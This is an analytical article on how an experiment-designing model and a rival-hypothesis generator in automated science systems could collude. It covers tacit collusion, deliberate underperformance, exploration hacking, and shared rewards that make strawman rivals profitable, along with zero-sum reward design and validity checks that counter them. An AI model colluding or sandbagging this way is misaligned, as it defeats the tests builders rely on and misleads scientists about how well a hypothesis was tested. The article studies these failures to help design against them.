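# Collusion between an experiment-designing model and its adversarial rival-hypothesis generator

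## The game between an experiment designer and a rival generator

Automated discovery systems use AI, today mostly large language models, to carry out parts of the scientific cycle: proposing a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, interpreting the result and revising the hypothesis. Several incompatible hypotheses usually fit the same data, and only an experiment for which they predict different results can show which one is right. Some builders therefore score an experiment by how well it distinguishes the main hypothesis from a rival.

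One natural way to test a hypothesis against rivals is to split the work between two models. An *experiment designer* holds the main hypothesis and chooses experiments that distinguish it from a rival. A *rival generator* has the task of proposing rivals that are as hard to beat as possible. The arrangement depends on the two models opposing each other. If they coordinate instead, the generator can propose weak rivals that the designer can easily beat, and the hypothesis will look well tested even though the experiments never seriously challenged it.

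### Why rewarding separation invites weak rivals

A formula can fit data without having the form of the law that produced them. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) ran PySR, a program that searches for formulas, on NewtonBench, a benchmark of deliberately altered physical laws. PySR's formulas matched the hidden law numerically in 74.5% of tasks but had the right mathematical form in only 24.1%. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because the wrong formulas already fitted such data.

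*Contrastive Discovery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that rejecting a hypothesis shows that one explanation is unlikely but not which alternative has better support. Its method scores a candidate discovery by how far the evidence shifts belief among mutually exclusive explanations. Across six scientific domains, it resolved more questions than methods that judge one hypothesis at a time on the same budget. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, warns that language-model agents produce plausible analyses very quickly, while the analyses that would have refuted a claim are often never run. It proposes that agents should mainly search for ways a claim can fail.

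Both papers favour testing against alternatives, but rewarding the designer for separating hypotheses creates a problem. Suppose the designer earns a *discrimination score*, D, which grows with the distance between the main hypothesis's predictions and the rival's. The easiest way to get a high D is to test against an absurd rival. Almost any trial will separate "this drug lowers blood pressure by ten points" from "this drug raises it by a hundred", and physicians learn nothing from the result. A *strawman rival* is one much weaker than the strongest rival available, so beating it shows little.

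One remedy is a prompt like the one in *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which addresses a single model as a scientist working alone and tells it to "actively attack your own hypothesis with the strongest alternative you can construct". This is sensible advice, but the model has just written the hypothesis it is told to attack, and if it also earned D, its reward would conflict with its instructions. A second model whose reward falls as D rises does not have that conflict. Human scientists do something similar in adversarial collaboration, where researchers who hold opposed theories design the deciding experiment together.

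A generator that gains from a low D also has easy ways to cheat. It can restate the main hypothesis in other words, which brings D to zero. It can also propose a rival too vague for any result to contradict, or one that differs from the main hypothesis by less than any instrument can detect. The rules therefore have to limit the generator to *admissible rivals*, which fit the data already collected, make definite predictions and differ testably from the main hypothesis. These conditions stop the generator from cheating to win, but they do much less to stop it from losing by proposing a strawman, which can satisfy all of them.

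### The max-min game and T-optimal design

Write η(x) for the outcome that the main hypothesis predicts at experimental setting x, and r(x) for the rival's prediction. An experiment ξ ("xi") assigns to each setting a share of the measurements. The discrimination score is the mean squared difference between the predictions, weighted by those shares:

D(ξ, r) = average over ξ of (η(x) − r(x))²

The designer chooses ξ to make D large and the generator chooses r, from the admissible set, to make D small. The purpose of the contest is to find the experiment that solves

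max over ξ of [ min over admissible r of D(ξ, r) ]

In words: the experiment whose score against its most awkward rival is as high as possible.

Statisticians have studied this problem for half a century as T-optimal design. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, call it "essentially a maximin problem" and trace it to Atkinson and Fedorov, who proposed in 1975 to fix one regression model and its parameters, fit the competing model to it as closely as possible, and choose the experiment that maximises the remaining gap. The same criterion extends to several competing models, with the minimum taken over the models as well as over each model's parameters. D also has a meaning outside the game. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, show that for nested models, where one is a special case of the other, a T-optimal experiment maximises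 the power of the standard likelihood-ratio test to detect small departures from the simpler model.

The original algorithm already looks like two players taking turns. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2018) describes the steps. The algorithm finds the rival that best fits the current experiment, finds the setting where that rival and the main hypothesis disagree most, and moves a little of the measurement effort there. It then repeats these steps with smaller and smaller moves. The scores converge slowly to the best attainable score, and the procedure can fail in practice with more than five model comparisons.

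Unlike a contest between language models, T-optimal design calculates the inner minimum over a family of curves that a statistician has written down in advance, so the calculation doesn't depend on a language model's incentives. A rival generator becomes necessary when nobody can write the family down, for instance when the rivals are causal explanations of a disease. The minimum then depends on what another model proposes, and D measures the strength of the test only if that model really tries to minimise D.

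### A worked example: a parabola against straight lines

Suppose the main hypothesis is y = x² for settings x between −1 and 1, and the admissible rivals are all straight lines, y = a + bx. Suppose also that nobody has taken a measurement yet, so every line still fits the data. No straight line matches the parabola over the whole interval, so the generator cannot win by copying the main hypothesis.

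An experiment that splits its measurements evenly between x = −1 and x = 1 scores exactly 0 against the flat line y = 1, because the parabola also equals 1 at both points. A straight line passes through any two points of the parabola, so no experiment with only two settings can guarantee the designer a score above 0.

The line y = 1 is farthest from the parabola at x = 0, so the algorithm shifts measurements there. If a share w of the measurements goes to x = 0 and the rest is split equally between the ends, the closest line is y = 1 − w, and the score against it is w(1 − w). This score peaks at 1/4 when w = 1/2. The best experiment therefore puts weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on x = −1, 0 and 1, and the strongest rival is y = 1/2.

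Neither side can improve on this pair. Against the balanced experiment, a general line scores ½[(1 − a)² + a² + b²], which has a minimum of 1/4 at a = 1/2 and b = 0. Against y = 1/2, the squared difference (x² − 1/2)² never exceeds 1/4 on the interval, so the designer can't raise the score by moving the measurements. The solution also meets Dette and Titoff's general conditions for a T-optimal experiment, because all the measurements are taken where the gap to the best-fitting rival is widest and the weighted gaps cancel.

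If the generator instead offers y = 0, the gap to the parabola is x², which is widest at the two ends. An experiment at x = −1 and x = 1 then scores 1, four times the honest value. The scores for three experiments against three rivals are as follows.

| Experiment | Rival y = 1/2 | Rival y = 0 | Rival y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 at −1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ends only: 1/2, 1/2 at −1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
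| Centre only: everything at 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

The ends-only experiment earns the top score of 1 against y = 0 and is worthless against y = 1. A reader who saw only the first score would think it the best of the three experiments. The balanced experiment never scores above 1/2 in the table, but it is the only one that scores at least 1/4 whichever line the generator picks.

A rival's strength can be measured by the highest score any experiment could get against it, where a lower score means a stronger rival. That score is 1/4 for y = 1/2 and 1 for both y = 0 and y = 1, which are strawmen. The definition of D sets no limit on the gain from a bad rival, so even weaker rivals are possible. For example, a single measurement at x = 0 scores 10,000 against y = 100.

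A rival's strength also depends on the data. Suppose an exact measurement at x = 0 has already returned 0. Only lines through the origin, y = bx, remain admissible, and the strongest is y = 0, because any tilt widens the gap at one end or the other. The ends-only experiment is now the right one, and its score of 1 is legitimate. To tell whether something has gone wrong, one therefore has to know what else the generator could have proposed at the time, as well as the rival and the score.

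### Who sees what before choosing

If both sides play optimally, the order of play doesn't affect the score. Dette and Titoff prove that the max-min value equals the min-max value, so the designer gets 1/4 in the example whether it commits before or after the generator. This result requires experiments that can spread measurements over several settings. A designer restricted to one setting would score 0 if it chose first, because the generator can find a line through any single point, and 1/4 if it chose second.

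The order of moves matters a great deal once the generator stops playing its best. In the first case, the designer sees the rival before choosing the experiment. The generator proposes y = 0. The designer looks for the experiment with the highest D, chooses the two ends and scores 1. The models have exchanged no messages, and the designer may have followed its instructions exactly. A generator that can predict how a competent designer will respond can lose on purpose without the designer's cooperation.

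Collusion is harder if each model must commit secretly, before seeing the other's choice. A designer that plays the balanced experiment then gets only 1/2 from the strawman y = 0. To get the full 1, it must choose only the ends, which scores 0 if the generator has picked y = 1. The table has two matched pairs that score 1 (y = 0 with the ends, y = 1 with the centre) and two mismatches that score 0, so the models need a hidden signal, a shared habit or some other way to coordinate on the same matched pair.

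Hiding the rival from the designer does no harm when both sides play well, because the balanced experiment guarantees 1/4 either way. It is a disadvantage when the generator is honest but limited, because the designer can't tailor the experiment to a rival it can't see. Such tailoring is the usual reason for wanting a concrete rival, and builders of discovery systems have tended to put that convenience ahead of secrecy.

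### Existing systems with similar roles

Four systems published in 2026 resemble this game. None of their papers describes training a rival generator on the negative of the designer's score or reports a test for collusion, so they are evidence of how people build such roles but not of how often the roles fail. In all four, whatever chooses the test has access to the hypotheses before choosing.

*Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents DASES, the system closest in form to the parabola game. Its explicit max-min objective is to find the hypothesis with the best worst-case performance over all admissible test environments. The adversary in DASES attacks with test environments instead of the rival hypotheses used in the parabola game. An Innovator proposes a candidate, such as a new loss function for training an image classifier, and may edit only that component. An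 Abyss Falsifier receives the candidate, its logs and the history of earlier failures, and builds tests meant to break it. A Mechanistic Causal Extractor then explains the failure and suggests a minimal correction.

A validity constraint determines which tests are admissible. In the paper's demonstration, the correct label of an image depends on the shape in the foreground, while the training images tie each label to a typical background. The Falsifier may swap backgrounds, thin the outlines or push a shape to the edge of the frame, but the shape must still determine the label. This constraint rules out unfair tests but allows easy ones. The paper's other safeguards, which include cryptographic fingerprints of all protected code, guard against a candidate that tampers with its own evaluation, so a Falsifier could set easy tests without violating any of them.

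The stated objective takes the minimum over every admissible environment, but the running system takes it only over the suite the Falsifier built. It accepts the first candidate that stays within preset error limits on that suite, so an easy suite would end the search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that survival holds only relative to the Falsifier's search budget. They don't name a language model behind the three roles or describe a reward that trains them, and they allow the Extractor to be partly merged with the Falsifier, so it is unclear whether the roles share a model. Their stage-by-stage table, captioned "Predicted", illustrates how a score can depend on the Falsifier's tests. Standard cross-entropy loss stays at 94.2% on ordinary validation, while its score on the adversarial tests drops from 43.8% to 31.6% after one new batch. Because the figures are labelled as predictions, they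 are weak evidence for any claim about how rigorously the Falsifier tested candidates.

AutoCog, the system described in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), starts with two theories of how people choose between products using expert ratings, each written as a runnable program. An agent for each theory proposes an experiment in which its own theory should outperform the other, together with a measure of that advantage. Before recruiting anyone, the system simulates both theories and accepts the proposal if their predictions differ reliably at the planned sample of 25 participants. It then collects the data, scores both theories on both experiments, and has the weaker one revised or replaced.

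The simulation check is a version of D, and a strawman would pass it more easily than a strong rival would. AutoCog guards against strawmen later in the cycle. A replacement theory keeps its place by predicting the accumulated human data better than the other candidates tried, so the selection doesn't favour theories that are easy to beat. In the run with simple yes-or-no ratings, the best theory's squared error against human choices fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. Apart from this test against human data, the roles are not independent, because one model, Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview, wrote the experiments, judged the results and revised the theories on both sides. The opposition between the advocates comes from their prompts.

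*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) uses similar roles entirely in simulation. Agents represent three established theories of how people sort things into categories, and each proposes experiments that most sharply separate its own theory from the others. The system, not the agents, chooses which experiment to run. It computes the expected information gain of each proposal, meaning how far its result should shift belief among the theories on average, and runs the one with the highest. A program called GeCCo, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4, writes the candidate models that represent the theories, so here too the rivals come from a single source. Expected information gain is calculated from those models as written, so it cannot reveal that somebody could have written a better model for the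 losing side.

LLM-AutoSciLab, the system that beat PySR on NewtonBench, uses two different models and has no adversary. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, samples candidate hypotheses in batches of five, up to a limit of twenty, until the mix of mathematical forms stabilizes. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, turns the pool into a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a set of regions worth searching. While confidence remains low, the system finds where the candidates' predictions differ most and experiments there. Kabra and colleagues did not train either model further or instruct either to oppose the other. The system recovered the right form of the law in 67.6% of NewtonBench tasks. Performance dropped substantially on all three benchmarks when the researchers removed the step that uses hypotheses to guide experiments.

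Choosing experiments by spread has a smaller version of D's weakness, because one candidate with wild predictions widens the spread and pulls the next experiment towards the place where those predictions are wildest. LLM-AutoSciLab limits this by discarding formulas that do not run or that return mostly infinite or undefined values, and by refitting the candidates to the data after each experiment. These measures are adequate protection against a small model that makes errors. A system that rewarded GPT-4o-mini for the spread would need much more protection, since the same model would write both the main hypothesis and the alternatives it is rewarded for beating.

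### Collusion and incompetence

*Collusion* is coordination by which the two models better achieve their own aims while defeating the purpose of the contest, so a weak rival alone does not amount to collusion. The models' aims are whatever their behaviour pursues, which may differ from the reward that the builders wrote down. Collusion is explicit when the models agree in plain words, covert when they hide the agreement in innocent-looking text, and tacit when each acts on what it expects the other to do, without exchanging messages.

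Under this definition, the generator must have been able to offer a stronger admissible rival and must have chosen a weaker one because that served its aims better. The designer must gain too, but it need not know why. A generator that offers y = 0 in the open game, counting on the designer to take the easy points, colludes tacitly even if the designer merely follows its own instructions. This one-sided case counts as collusion here because the effect on the science is identical and the generator's plan works only if the designer replies as predicted, though some readers will prefer to call it sabotage or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Under a strictly zero-sum reward, the generator loses exactly what the designer gains, so it would offer y = 0 only if something outside that reward made up the loss.

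A generator is incompetent if it offers the best rival it can find and that rival is poor. Chandramouli and colleagues seem to have seen a case of this. Their system identified all three theories perfectly from noise-free data. When more than a tenth of the data were random responses, it could no longer recover RULEX, the theory that people learn simple rules and memorise the exceptions, but it still recovered a competing theory based on stored examples at every noise level. The researchers suspect that GeCCo more readily writes models in the style of the other two theories. If so, RULEX would have been represented by a weak model even though no part of the system had an incentive to make it lose.

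The designer can also choose a poor experiment without colluding. T-optimal experiments depend on the parameters that the experimenter assumes for the fixed model, and the 2013 paper on robust designs shows that a wrong assumption can greatly weaken them. In its comparison of two dose-response curves, nobody had deliberately chosen a weak rival, but an experiment optimized for the wrong baseline curve achieved less than 15% of the best experiment's separation for part of the parameter range.

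In the parabola game, collusion and incompetence can produce the same log entry: rival y = 0, experiment at the two ends, score 1. A colluding generator knew of y = 1/2, or could easily have found it, and would have proposed it if the strawman had stopped earning reward, whereas an incompetent one would have proposed y = 0 under any reward. The log of a single round can't distinguish the two because it doesn't show what the generator would have done in other circumstances. An investigator has to change the incentives or search independently for the rival that the generator left out.

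## What a strictly zero-sum reward rules out, and what it needs to work

A builder who can't detect collusion from the log can try to remove the incentive for it with a *zero-sum* reward, in which one model's gain is the other's loss. If the designer earns D and the generator earns −D, a generator that helps the designer by proposing a weak rival hypothesis lowers its own reward by the same amount. The two models therefore can't both gain by colluding. But this result from game theory assumes that both players optimize only this reward and play well, and trained language models may not meet either assumption.

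### Why no deal can raise both rewards

For any rival r and experiment ξ, the two rewards are D(ξ, r) and −D(ξ, r), which add up to zero. An agreement, a hidden signal or a coin toss that both models can see changes only which pairs of rival and experiment occur, and how often. The models' average rewards therefore also add up to zero, so anything that raises the designer's average reward lowers the generator's by the same amount.

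The two models' rewards must sum to a constant, but it doesn't have to be zero. Rewarding the generator with 1 − D instead of −D adds one point in every round whatever it does, so its ranking of the possible rivals stays the same. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, notes that adding or subtracting a constant turns any two-player constant-sum game into a strategically identical zero-sum one.

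In the parabola game, the designer can score at most 1/4 against the line y = 1/2, but 1 against y = 0. A generator that offers y = 0 instead of y = 1/2 therefore earns −1 instead of −1/4, a loss of 3/4. The designer can't make up this loss and still come out ahead, because it can only do so by giving up its own score, and giving up the full 3/4 would erase its gain.

### What a shared random device can achieve

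The models can't both gain, but this alone does not determine the score they will reach. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 does. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. Write p for the designer's randomised choice, q for the generator's and D(p, q) for the average score. The theorem states that

max over p of [ min over q of D(p, q) ] = min over q of [ max over p of D(p, q) ] = v

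The number v is the *value* of the game. The designer has a strategy that guarantees it at least v on average, and the generator has one that holds the designer to at most v. If the parabola game allows only the settings −1, 0 and 1 and the lines y = 0, y = 1/2 and y = 1, its value is 1/4. The designer guarantees itself this value with the balanced experiment, and the generator holds the designer to it with y = 1/2. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, shows that the pairs of strategies with these guarantees are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, the pairs from which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy.

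A Nash equilibrium assumes that the players randomise independently, but two models might act on the same random number. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the *correlated equilibrium*, which covers this case. A device draws a pair of moves from a distribution that both players know, and privately recommends to each player its move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, having seen its recommendation, can expect to gain by choosing a different move. When the players' interests partly coincide, such a device can leave both better off than any Nash equilibrium would.

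In a zero-sum game, the designer and the generator can't both gain by correlating their play. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, proves that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives one player exactly v, the value of the game, and the other −v. The parabola game shows why. The designer can ignore its recommendation and run the balanced experiment, which guarantees at least v, so any equilibrium must give it at least that much. The generator can likewise ignore its recommendation and offer y = 1/2, so it must receive at least −v. Since the two rewards add up to zero, they must be exactly v and −v. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives the same reason for ignoring correlation in zero-sum games, which is that at least one player can always switch to independent play without losing anything.

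Suppose the models must commit secretly and use a shared coin to pick one of the two matched pairs that score 1. On heads, the generator proposes y = 0 and the designer measures the ends; on tails, the generator proposes y = 1 and the designer measures the centre. A generator that sees heads can predict that the designer will measure the ends, where y = 1 would score 0. It gains a full point by switching to y = 1, so the arrangement fails unless something outside the reward stops the generator from switching.

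### Repeated rounds and swapped roles

Repeating the game doesn't help the designer and generator cooperate, although repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players return favours and punish betrayals. Over a hundred rounds, the designer earns the sum of its scores and the generator earns minus that sum, so the whole series is also zero-sum. If every round starts from the same data, the value of the series is 25. The designer can secure 25 by running the balanced experiment every time, and the generator can hold it to 25 by always offering y = 1/2. Any exchange of favours that gives one of them a better result than this gives the other a worse one.

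Swapping roles leaves the total constant too. Suppose two models take turns as designer and agree to offer each other strawmen. Each earns 1 in one round and −1 in the other, for a total of 0. With honest play, each earns 1/4 in one round and −1/4 in the other, which also totals 0. Either model can gain 3/4 by offering y = 1/2 instead of a strawman.

However, swapping roles is less safe than keeping them fixed in one respect. A generator with a fixed role loses 3/4 every time it offers a strawman. If the models alternate roles, these losses cancel as long as both keep to the agreement, so even a small outside benefit from high scores could make the exchange worthwhile for both.

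The two models' rewards also have to sum to a constant after each model's weighting of future rounds is applied. Suppose the generator weights all rounds equally, while the designer gives each round half the weight of the one before. The generator sets y = 0 now, and in return the designer deliberately scores 0 in the next four rounds. The generator loses 1 point instead of the 5/4 it would lose over five honest rounds. The designer gets 1 point immediately, compared with a weighted total of about 0.48 from five honest rounds. Both gain, provided the designer does score 0 in the later rounds. Builders can remove this incentive by weighting future rounds identically for both models.

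### What the models have to want

The zero-sum argument applies to whatever quantity governs each model's behaviour. Builders control the training reward, but training may produce different aims. For example, a generator might come to favour the main hypothesis because it resembles what the generator would have written. Such a generator would still lose 3/4 in reward by offering y = 0, but it would accept that loss if it valued the hypothesis's success more. For a model with aims of its own, the zero-sum reward discourages strawmen but may not be enough to prevent them.

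The reward must also cover all of the model's incentives. Even if the contest itself is zero-sum, the surrounding system can give both models a bonus for a finished project or a satisfied user. If that bonus rises when the rival loses, the models' total reward is no longer constant.

If a single model played both roles and aimed to maximize its combined reward, it would have no reason to prefer a strong rival hypothesis to a weak one, because the total is always zero. Training usually updates each role on that role's own reward, which encourages the roles to compete. But both sets of updates change the same weights, so the model may still not behave like two opponents.

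### Weak play that training never corrects

The minimax theorem describes players that find their best strategies, and some learning algorithms come with a matching guarantee. A *no-regret* algorithm does nearly as well on average as the best single choice it could have repeated throughout. When two such algorithms play each other, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser version of Aumann's correlated equilibrium in which each player decides whether to follow the device before seeing its recommendation. MacQueen proves that in a two-player zero-sum game, the players form a Nash equilibrium if each independently chooses its moves with the probabilities they have in the coarse correlated equilibrium. If that equilibrium is only approximate, so that no player can gain more than ε by departing from it, then none can gain more than 2ε by departing from the independent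 strategies.

Reinforcement learning on a large language model has no such guarantee. The model produces a set of attempts, and training makes the ones with higher reward more likely. If the generator never tries y = 1/2, the reward of −1/4 for that choice never affects training. Training can then only reinforce strawmen, and the generator may settle on the least bad one.

A generator may propose only weak rivals because it lacks the knowledge to think of better ones. A model with other goals could also do this deliberately, so that training never has a strong rival to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses its title as the general term for an agent strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. The zero-sum penalty would still apply in every round, but it could not teach the generator to do something it never tried. Builders can make training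 less dependent on the generator's own attempts by adding strong rivals from elsewhere. When the rivals are formulas, the T-optimal algorithm can calculate them.

### Near-copies, vague rivals and admissibility checks

A generator whose reward is −D also has the opposite incentive, since a near-copy of the main hypothesis or an untestable rival would give it a reward near the maximum of 0. The admissibility conditions exclude such rivals only if builders enforce each condition with a check that neither model controls.

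A program can check the rival's fit to the data by comparing its predictions with every stored observation, and reject the rival if the errors are larger than measurement noise would explain. It must repeat this check after every experiment, because new data can rule out rivals that fit before. Suppose earlier observations in the parabola game returned y = 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. These exclude y = 0 and y = 1/2, and the only straight line that still fits is y = 1. The decisive experiment is now at x = 0, where the parabola predicts 0 and the line predicts 1, so the designer legitimately scores 1 there. If the program used outdated data, it would still admit y = 0, and the designer could score 1 by repeating a measurement at x = −1 or x = 1, where the result is already known.

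A strictly zero-sum reward needs rivals that make definite predictions, so the generator can submit its rival as a program that returns a number for each permitted setting. The system should lock the program before the designer chooses an experiment, so that the generator can't reinterpret the rival afterwards. It should also run the program twice to confirm that it gives the same answer.

The check can require the two predictions to differ by some minimum amount in at least one experiment the designer can run. Without a minimum, if the rules allowed any curve of the form y = ax², the generator could offer y = 0.99x², which never differs from the parabola y = x² by more than 0.01. With a minimum of 0.2, the closest permitted curves are y = 0.8x² and y = 1.2x². The check should compare predictions because a program that compares text can classify a reworded copy as original.

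An uninformative rival can still pass these checks. For example, a curve that matches the parabola except for a spike of height 0.2 at x = 0.37 fits the existing data, makes definite predictions and differs measurably from the parabola. The designer can score only 0.04 against it, so the generator will propose it rather than y = 1/2, although refuting it would teach scientists almost nothing. Excluding such curves means limiting their complexity or requiring a plausible mechanism, and either involves scientific judgement.

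The generator's reward for a rival that fails the check also has to be set carefully. Under a reward of −D, honest play earns −1/4 in the parabola game, so if a rejected rival earned 0, rejection would be the generator's best result. The system can make the generator try again until it produces an admissible rival. Alternatively, it can give the generator 1 − D for an admissible rival and 0 for a rejected one, and give the designer the full point when a rival is rejected, which keeps the total at 1. That point must then not count as evidence for the hypothesis.

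### Evidence from proposer-solver training

No published experiment has tested these rewards on a generator of rival scientific hypotheses. The nearest evidence comes from *self-play* training, in which a proposer sets problems and a solver tries to answer them. Many such systems give the proposer a difficulty reward, which rises as the solver's success rate falls. An easy question is roughly analogous to a strawman hypothesis.

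In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer received a known answer, searched a document collection and wrote a question leading to that answer. The solver then searched for the answer without seeing the proposer's notes. The solver earned 1 for a correct reply, and the proposer earned 1 minus the solver's average success over five attempts, so the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward for an admitted question added up to 1.

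When the proposer was frozen, the solver's reward soon levelled off near 0.9. When both roles learned, the solver's reward rose and then slipped slightly, while a separate model rated the questions as progressively harder. Training both roles raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 41.5 to 49.5 on seven question-answering benchmarks. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2, and training only the proposer raised it to 41.7. The proposer did not end up setting easy questions, even though it shared its weights with the solver that would have answered them. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not look for collusion, and their runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps.

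The opposed rewards also needed a validity check. Lu and colleagues admitted a question only if a model could answer it correctly from the documents that the proposer had found. The proposer could exploit a simple version of this check. For example, it could generate a question from five biographies about who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those pages but practically impossible to answer through an open search. Mixing four unrelated documents into the check discouraged such questions. With these documents added, the trained model averaged 60.0 on general questions and 41.6 on questions needing several steps, compared with 49.5 and 36.7 without any check.

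The same team found that penalising invalid questions could be worse than giving them no reward. When the researchers changed the proposer's reward for an invalid question from zero, as in the main runs, to −0.1, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which the penalty pushed the proposer away from its current behaviour, which made its output more random and caused more questions to fail. Meanwhile, the solver's reward kept rising because there were fewer and fewer new valid questions and it was training repeatedly on a small, fixed set of old ones. The penalty run reused old questions without limit, but a run with the same reuse policy and no penalty still improved, so the penalty is the more likely cause. In a discovery system, a similar failure could cause the designer's scores to rise after the generator had stopped producing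 usable rival hypotheses.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the validity check and the rewards separately. Their proposer wrote a short Python program with an input, the solver predicted the output, and the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. The validity check was a gate that admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the solver for matching the true output in some runs and for agreeing with its other attempts in others. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return one integer. The table gives the solver's final accuracy.

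| Solver's reward | Gate | Python task | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Matching the true output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreeing with itself | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Matching the true output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreeing with itself | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

The run closest to a zero-sum contest based both rewards on the true output. It reached 0.71 on the Python task with the gate and 0.002 without it. Without the gate, the proposer produced programs whose output depended on random hashing, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, and the solver could learn nothing from them. These programs correspond to a rival hypothesis that makes no definite prediction. In the artificial language, where ambiguous output is impossible, a solver rewarded for true answers stayed near its starting level without any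 gate.

A leaky gate also did damage when Pu and colleagues tested it in the version that rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself. When the gate let through 5% of the failing programs, test accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks widened from 0.16 to 0.44. When the leak grew from 20% to 40%, accuracy on the main task dropped from 0.651 to 0.004. Even with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled. Loosening the gate did not raise that share, at least for leaks of up to 20%. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems of suitable difficulty, not to the gate. A rival generator might run short of new rivals in the same way, and relaxing the admissibility rules would be a poor remedy.

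*CompassPlay* (2026) rewarded a proposer for setting tasks that would push the solver's learning in the same direction as a reference task. In its theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see the reference theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of its eligible proposals were close copies of it, many with only the names changed. Under an ordinary difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which was higher when the proposal shared fewer words with the reference, kept copying below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards.

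CompassPlay did not use −D as its reward, and the researchers ran each theorem-proving method only once. Still, the incentive is close to the rival generator's, because a model sees a text and gets more reward for staying near it. Rewarding novelty alone also worked poorly. The proposer copied nothing, but its solver proved on average 7.9 fewer theorems than one trained with the difficulty reward, while a solver trained with the combined reward proved 13.6 more.

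### Debate and the need for a sound judge

The constant-sum argument holds for whatever score the system assigns, even a wrong one. When both hypotheses are formulas, a computer can calculate D and check the fit against real measurements. When they are written in words, someone has to decide what each predicts and whether the data allow it. If a judge's opinion sets the score, the models still can't both gain from a deal, but each one's best strategy is to influence the judge. A generator might win by persuading the judge that a vague rival hypothesis is precise.

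Research on debate has dealt with this problem for years. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge picks the winner. Because the reward is zero-sum, each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. Irving and colleagues hoped this would make honest argument the winning strategy, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the original paper supported the idea with image-classification experiments, in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge.

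Later experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer. According to the same 2026 paper, debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had read a passage hidden from the judge and could present evidence from it. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding, logic and tasks that combine text with images, where stronger models argued before weaker judges.

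The judge's quality also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no such improvement. Weaker language models showed no comparable gain as judges in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, lists making judges harder to exploit as future work.

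These experiments measured judges' accuracy, not collusion between debaters. But they suggest that a discovery system with a small language model as its referee would be unreliable even if its rewards summed exactly to zero. The referee would have much less to decide if both hypotheses had to be runnable programs.

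## How shared rewards make a weak rival profitable

Even when a contest's scoring is zero-sum, both models can be better off with a weak rival, because training and deployment usually add other rewards for the same work. A *shared reward* is one that rises for both models when the designer beats the rival. The generator prefers a weak rival if the increase in its shared reward is larger than what it loses in the contest.

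### Where the shared payments come from

The most obvious shared reward is a bonus for the whole system. A company that runs a discovery system wants findings, so it may credit every component when a project produces a decisive result or a publishable paper. An experiment that refutes a rival by a wide margin looks more decisive than one that barely separates two hypotheses, so the bonus tends to rise with D even if D isn't part of the reward rule. It is safer to give the bonus only after an independent laboratory replicates the finding, because a weak rival doesn't make the main hypothesis true.

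Builders can also create a shared reward by pooling the two models' rewards and training both roles on the sum. The rewards for winning and losing the contest then cancel out, so both roles learn only from whatever is left, such as the bonus for a finished project.

A builder may also have a judge model rate how productive each exchange was. The judge will probably give a higher rating when the designer finds a clean test and gets a clear answer than when a strong rival hypothesis keeps the matter in doubt. If the designer and the generator are both rewarded according to this rating, the generator has a reason to propose a weak rival that lets the designer get a clear answer.

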